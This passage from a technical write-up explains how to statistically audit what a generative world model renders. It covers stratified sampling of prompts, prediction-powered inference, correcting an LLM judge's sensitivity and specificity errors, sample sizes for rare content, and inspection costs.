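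The gain from proportional division follows from the variance of the estimate. If there are $n$ renders, class $k$ receives $n w_k$ of them, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{S}) = \sum_k w_k^2\, \frac{q_k(1-q_k)}{n w_k} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_k w_k\, q_k(1-q_k)$$

The sum on the right is the average variance within the classes, which is the part of the total variance that the classes leave unexplained. A simple random sample has a variance of $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/n$, where $Y$ is 1 for a world with a person and 0 for a world without one. If the classes explain a share $R^2$ of the total variance, the variance under proportional division is

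$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{S}) = (1 - R^2)\, \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}$$

The developer therefore needs only $1 - R^2$ times as many renders for the same precision, where $R^2$ is the share of variance that the classes explain. In the example that share is about 30 per cent, so 280 renders give the precision that would otherwise take 400.

The more accurately the classes predict what a world contains, the fewer renders are needed. In the example with a prompt rewriter, 1,070 conditioning texts mention a person, and people appear in 90 per cent of those worlds and 2.8 per cent of the others. Classes based on the conditioning text explain about 68 per cent of the variance, so about 127 renders would be enough. This reduction in renders is a practical reason to log the conditioning text, even if nobody intends to read it.

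The developer could also form the classes by having a language model rate how likely each prompt is to produce a world with a person in it, then dividing the ratings into bands. Kono calculated how much of the possible saving is lost by using bands when the rating and the property being estimated are both normally distributed. Eight bands with equal shares of the cases keep 96 per cent of the saving, and fourteen keep 99 per cent. A yes-or-no property isn't normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide, but a developer would probably gain little from using dozens of bands. For omissions on an open model, the demand score could serve as the rating.

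Sorting also takes effort. In the example it saves 120 renders, so sorting all ten thousand prompts is worthwhile only if sorting a prompt takes less than 1.2 per cent of the effort of rendering and inspecting a world. If the developer instead sorts 2,000 randomly chosen prompts, about 300 renders give the same precision as 400 without sorting. Kono also notes that the method has no advantage if the easier measurement is uncorrelated with the harder one.

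If 10 per cent of the prompts in the next batch request people, and the measured rates of 90 and 8 per cent still apply, about 16.2 per cent of the worlds should contain people.

### The prompt audit as a prediction

A prompt audit in effect makes a prediction about every world, and some of those predictions are wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* is a method for using predictions from any source without assuming they are accurate. To estimate an average, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average the predictions over a large set, then subtract the average error measured on a small set with known answers. They acknowledge that survey statisticians call this the difference estimator.

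A later version gives the predictions an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{S} = \bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if a prompt asks for a person and 0 otherwise, and the bars denote averages. Suppose a simple random sample of 400 prompts happens to include 26 that ask for a person, or 6.5 per cent, and people appear in 53 of the worlds, or 13.25 per cent. The sample has too many requests, so its share of people is probably too high as well. The best weight is the difference between the two rates, 0.82, and the corrected estimate is

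$$0.1325 + 0.82\,(0.05 - 0.065) \approx 0.120$$

The margin is again about 2.7 points. The developer can therefore still use a sample drawn before anybody sorted the prompts.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports a result for machine translation that is similar to the renders-saved result. It combines human scores for a few translations with automatic scores for many, and shows that the fraction of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic scores, measured on the differences between two translation systems. For a prompt audit, the squared correlation between $f$ and $Y$ is the 30 per cent that the classes explain.

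Because the correlation is squared, a score that is negatively correlated with human judgement still reduces the number of human labels needed. Similarly, suppose a generator shows people in every world whose prompt doesn't ask for them, and in no others. After checking a few renders from prompts that ask for people and a few from prompts that don't, an auditor can predict from a prompt whether its world will contain people.

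### When a judge model does the inspecting

So far the inspector has made no mistakes. A judge model makes two kinds, which its *sensitivity* and *specificity* describe. Sensitivity is the share of worlds with a person in which the judge reports one. Specificity is the share of worlds without a person in which it reports none. If both are 90 per cent, the judge will report people in

$$0.90 \times 0.121 + 0.10 \times 0.879 \approx 0.197$$

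or 19.7 per cent of worlds instead of 12.1. Most worlds have no people, so false alarms far outnumber misses. If the generator never produced a person at all, the judge would still report 10 per cent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With $p$ for the share the judge reports, $s_e$ for sensitivity and $s_p$ for specificity, it is

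$$S = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1} = \frac{0.1968 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.121$$

The developer needs human-labelled worlds to estimate $s_e$ and $s_p$. An overall agreement rate, such as the 90.2 per cent that GRADE reports for its judge, can't replace these two estimates, because a judge that always answered "no" would agree with people on 87.9 per cent of worlds in the example.

The correction removes bias but widens the margin of error, because it divides any error in $p$ by $s_e + s_p - 1$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when this divisor is small. For a judge with a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 50 per cent, the correction would multiply every error in $p$ by ten.

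Prediction-powered inference can also correct a judge, with the judge's answers as the predictions. Suppose a developer renders 2,000 worlds, the judge labels all of them, and people check a random 200. With the error rates above, the approximate margins are:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 4.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 5.7 |
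| Prediction-powered inference, full weight on the judge | 4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 3.5 |
| The same, within the two prompt classes | 3.1 |

With the sensitivity and specificity correction, using this judge gives a worse estimate than using no judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples. The row with prompt classes follows *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024), which found that sorting the data into classes can considerably improve the basic estimates. But if the checks are divided among the classes in proportion to their size, people would check only ten worlds whose prompts ask for a person, and the formula is optimistic for such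 a small group.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the older correction because it stays unbiased when the human-labelled worlds differ in make-up from the worlds under audit. Prediction-powered inference can fail in that case, but it is the better choice if people label a random part of the current batch. If the labels come from an earlier batch, the older correction is safer, but only while the judge's error rates stay the same. If an update makes the worlds harder to read and the judge's specificity falls to 85 per cent, a developer who still uses 90 would calculate a share of 17.6 per cent instead of 12.1.

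Using a judge also doesn't reduce the number of renders needed. In the last row of the table, 2,000 renders and 200 human checks give about the same margin of error as having people inspect a simple random sample of 400 worlds. If rendering costs more than watching, the developer should render fewer worlds and have people watch all of them.

### The audit step by step

1. Turn each property into a question with a time limit, such as "Is a person visible at any point in the first minute?"
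2. Log the conditioning text for every prompt and sort that text into classes. If the provider doesn't reveal it, sort the written prompts.
3. Draw prompts at random within each class and give every render a new seed.
4. Let the agent that will train in the worlds control the camera for a full training episode, and keep the video.
5. Have the judge check early and late frames, and have people watch a random part of the sample.
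6. Calculate each share with its margin, and record the versions of the generator, rewriter, judge and agent.
7. Repeat the audit after any of these changes.

New seeds matter because a result from one seed may not hold for others. Rendering 400 prompts once each generally gives a better estimate of an overall share than rendering 100 prompts four times each. If some prompts always produce a person and the rest never do, the three extra renders of each prompt add no information. A developer needs repeats to measure how much worlds vary for a single prompt, and can get them by rendering a few dozen of the prompts with five seeds each.

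Late frames matter because content can appear or vanish during an episode. A judge given one frame every ten seconds will receive at least one frame of anything that stays in view that long. However, its false alarms accumulate from frame to frame, as a safety filter's do. If specificity is 90 per cent for a single frame and the errors are independent, the judge will be correct on all six frames of a one-minute world without the content only 53 per cent of the time. The developer therefore has to measure the judge's error rates for whole episodes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judge models that monitor transaction agents, warns against a similar mismatch between the unit used to measure sensitivity and the unit used for the reported rate.

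When repeating the audit after an update, the developer should render the same prompts. In tests on six machine translation datasets, Gao and colleagues found that comparing two systems on the same inputs generally gave more precise results than using different inputs. Even so, 400 renders before and after will reveal only fairly large changes. The audit would probably detect the 6.7-point rise in the earlier example, where an update raised the unprompted rate from 8 to 15 per cent. It would usually miss a rise from 8 to 10 per cent, which changes the share by only 1.9 points.

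### What inspection costs

Rassin and colleagues report a cost of $0.75 to measure one attribute across 600 images, using a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 to check them. That is about an eighth of a cent per image, so checking six frames from each of 2,000 worlds would cost about $15 per property. This price is for questions about still images, so it excludes rendering and is a poor guide to the price of a judge that watches whole videos.

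A person would need 6.7 hours to watch 400 one-minute episodes once, 4.7 hours to watch 280, and 167 hours to watch all 10,000.

### Rare properties

Finding no knives in 400 worlds doesn't establish that the other worlds have none. If knives appeared in 0.75 per cent of worlds, or 75 in ten thousand, a sample of 400 would still miss them all about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 renders without a knife.

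Using a judge to check the sample makes it harder to put a limit on the true rate. *Catching One in Five* points out that, without independent human labels, a judge's report of 0 per cent sets no such limit, because the judge may be unable to detect the problem. If human labels show that the judge catches one knife in five, its report of no knives in 400 worlds is compatible with knives in 3.7 per cent of them, even if it never raises a false alarm.

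To measure the judge's sensitivity to something rare, the developer needs examples of it. The developer can render prompts that ask for knives and see how many the judge finds. This could overestimate sensitivity, because a requested knife will probably lie in plain view, while an unrequested one may be half hidden on a shelf.

A developer can use the prompts to guide the search by rendering more kitchens and workshops, where knives seem most likely, and then weighting the results to match each scene type's true share. This helps less with finding knives in unexpected places, because fewer renders are left for other types of scene.

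### Properties nobody thought to ask about

Like GRADE, this method can't measure an attribute nobody asks about, such as whether the doors in the worlds are always open, even with a larger sample of rendered worlds.

Conditional-Vendi doesn't require a named property, but it needs many samples. Jalali and colleagues therefore offer an approximation for large sets and a companion score, Conditional-RKE, whose error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. A low score on either might prompt a closer look, but it wouldn't identify the doors as the reason.

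People who watch the worlds may notice the doors by chance. A developer can make this more likely by asking them to write down anything that recurs or surprises them, and can then turn their notes into questions for the judge. The judge needs to answer these questions on worlds other than the ones that suggested them. Otherwise a coincidence in thirty worlds will look like a tendency of the generator.
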